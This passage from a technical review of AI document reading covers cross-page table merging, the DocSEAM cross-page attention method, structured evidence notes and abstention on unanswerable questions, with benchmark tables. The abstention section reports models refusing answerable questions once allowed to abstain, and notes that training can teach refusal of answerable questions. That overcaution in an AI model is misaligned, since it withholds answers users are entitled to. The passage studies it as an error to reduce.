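Explicit rules clearly work best for tables, at least on these documents, but they can also join tables that should stay apart. For example, if the 2025 and 2026 budgets have the same columns and appear on consecutive pages, wrongly merging them produces a combined total that appears nowhere in the document. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026) introduces a harder test, with 100 documents of 103 to 300 pages and many more continued tables and paragraphs.

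### Sending context with each region

A system can also copy the column headers, units, captions and footnotes into the prompt for each crop. If the prompt includes "Sales (£ thousands)", the model can interpret a cell containing 1,250 as sales of £1,250,000. But the system first has to match each header to the right crop, and a wrong header is worse than none because little in the crop would reveal the error. No published test seems to have compared the same crops with and without their headers.

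DocSEAM does something similar inside the model, after the image encoder:

1. It takes the visual tokens of a page together with those of the pages before and after it.
2. Two added layers let the tokens on the middle page collect information from both neighbours.
3. Each token has learned gates, with values from 0 to 1, that control how much it sends to and receives from each neighbour.
4. The decoder gets the updated tokens for the middle page, so the total number of tokens stays the same.

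The model multiplies the raw attention weight between tokens on different pages by the sender's gate and the receiver's gate, so a link is strong only when both gates are open. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, for example, 9% of the raw weight remains. In practice, the gates for the next page opened mostly near the bottom of a page, where text is likely to continue onto the next one.

To check that the neighbouring pages mattered, Nguyen and Loy trained a version that received copies of the middle page in place of its neighbours. It scored 45.1% on MMLongBench-Doc, against 58.3% with the real neighbours and 44.5% for a fine-tuned model without DocSEAM. But the original model scored 57.1% before fine-tuning, so most of DocSEAM's gain over the fine-tuned model only restores accuracy that fine-tuning had lost. The results are more convincing on LongDocURL, where DocSEAM beat the original model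 by 11.5 points on questions with evidence on two adjacent pages, and by only 5.5 to 5.9 points when the evidence was on one page or on pages that weren't adjacent.

### Structured notes and a last look at the page

A model that reads the regions separately can record each finding as a structured note. A note on the sales figure would give the value, its row and column labels, the unit, the page number and the coordinates of the cell. If the header isn't visible, the model should leave that field empty to prompt the final model to look for it. The coordinates also help the final model recognise duplicate notes on the same item from overlapping regions.

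Models are still poor at writing such notes. Feng and colleagues asked for pages, boxes and facts along with each answer, and counted how many correct answers came with complete evidence. GPT-5.4 did best, but only 29% of its correct answers had complete evidence, and another 19% were incomplete on all three. The standard is strict, since one missing page or loose box is enough to fail, but a final model that relied on these notes would often lack something it needed.

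A final pass over the whole page can restore context that the notes or transcripts lost. *Locating Failure* tests this on evidence pages from MMLongBench-Doc. PaddleOCR-VL first cropped and transcribed the pages, and Qwen3-VL-8B then answered from the joined transcript, the page images, or both.

| Where the evidence is | Transcript only (%) | Images only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 19.1 | 43.3 | 45.5 |
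| Figures | 23.8 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| Page layout | 37.3 | 44.1 | 50.8 |
| Text | 47.8 | 44.3 | 55.3 |
| Tables | 48.4 | 37.8 | 48.4 |

Adding the images to the transcript helped most with charts and figures, whose colours and shapes a transcript can easily lose. It didn't help with tables. Each image was limited to about half a million pixels, too few to show small print clearly, so the whole-page images mainly added context to the detail in the transcript.

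Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in *DISCO* when they replaced images with transcripts. On infographics, 77.8% of answers contained the correct text when models worked directly from the image, compared with 63.7% when models transcribed the image first and answered from the transcript. Neither experiment compared region-by-region answers with and without a final check, so the number of false claims such a check would catch is unknown.

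### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

A model that sees only part of a document should be able to report when the answer isn't there. *Locating Failure* tested whether adding an instruction to write "Not answerable" when the pages didn't contain the answer helped. Some prompts also included an instruction to reason first.

| Instructions | Qwen3-VL-8B: unanswerable questions refused (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B: answerable questions refused (%) | Gemma 3 12B: unanswerable questions refused (%) | Gemma 3 12B: answerable questions refused (%) |
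|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 6.2 | 43.9 | 6.3 |
| Abstain if necessary | 74.6 | 27.7 | 73.4 | 35.1 |
| Reason, then abstain if necessary | 85.5 | 19.9 | 70.1 | 32.5 |

Allowing the models to abstain greatly reduced unsupported answers, but both then refused many questions they had the evidence to answer. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 41.4% to 53.0%, about the same as without any instructions. Gemma's accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

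Even Qwen's best result would be inadequate for a search through many regions. If Qwen gave an unsupported answer for 14.5% of irrelevant regions, and the errors were independent, a search through 16 such regions would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false answer (1 − 0.855¹⁶). The true figure should be lower, because the 14.5% rate was measured on unanswerable questions shown with the three pages that matched them best, and most irrelevant regions would be less misleading.

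In DocScope, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly handled 75.5% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-5.4 handled 44.9%. Qwen3-VL-235B got 85.7%, but it correctly answered fewer than half of the answerable questions. The test has only about 49 unanswerable questions, so each one changes the score by about two points.

Labelling a question as unanswerable is hard for people too, because they must check the whole document. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, describes a question that appeared twice in the original, once with the answer 46% and once labelled unanswerable, although the document gives the answer on page 97.

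Training can target these errors. To train a document agent, *InSight-doc* (2026) started with 5,812 unanswerable questions and kept the 1,614 on which Qwen3-VL-32B failed to abstain. Some questions came from full scientific papers but were asked about the papers' posters. The developers treated a poster question as unanswerable if GPT-5's answer from the poster didn't match the original answer. But GPT-5 may sometimes have misread the poster, and training on those questions would teach the agent to refuse questions it could have answered.

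Abstaining region by region also causes a problem when the evidence is split. If one crop contains the value 1,250 and another contains its column header, the model should decline to answer from either crop alone. A system that keeps only the answers would then report that the document doesn't give the sales figure. Each refusal therefore needs to include any partial evidence, such as "1,250, column header not visible", so that the final model can join the two pieces or look at the page again.
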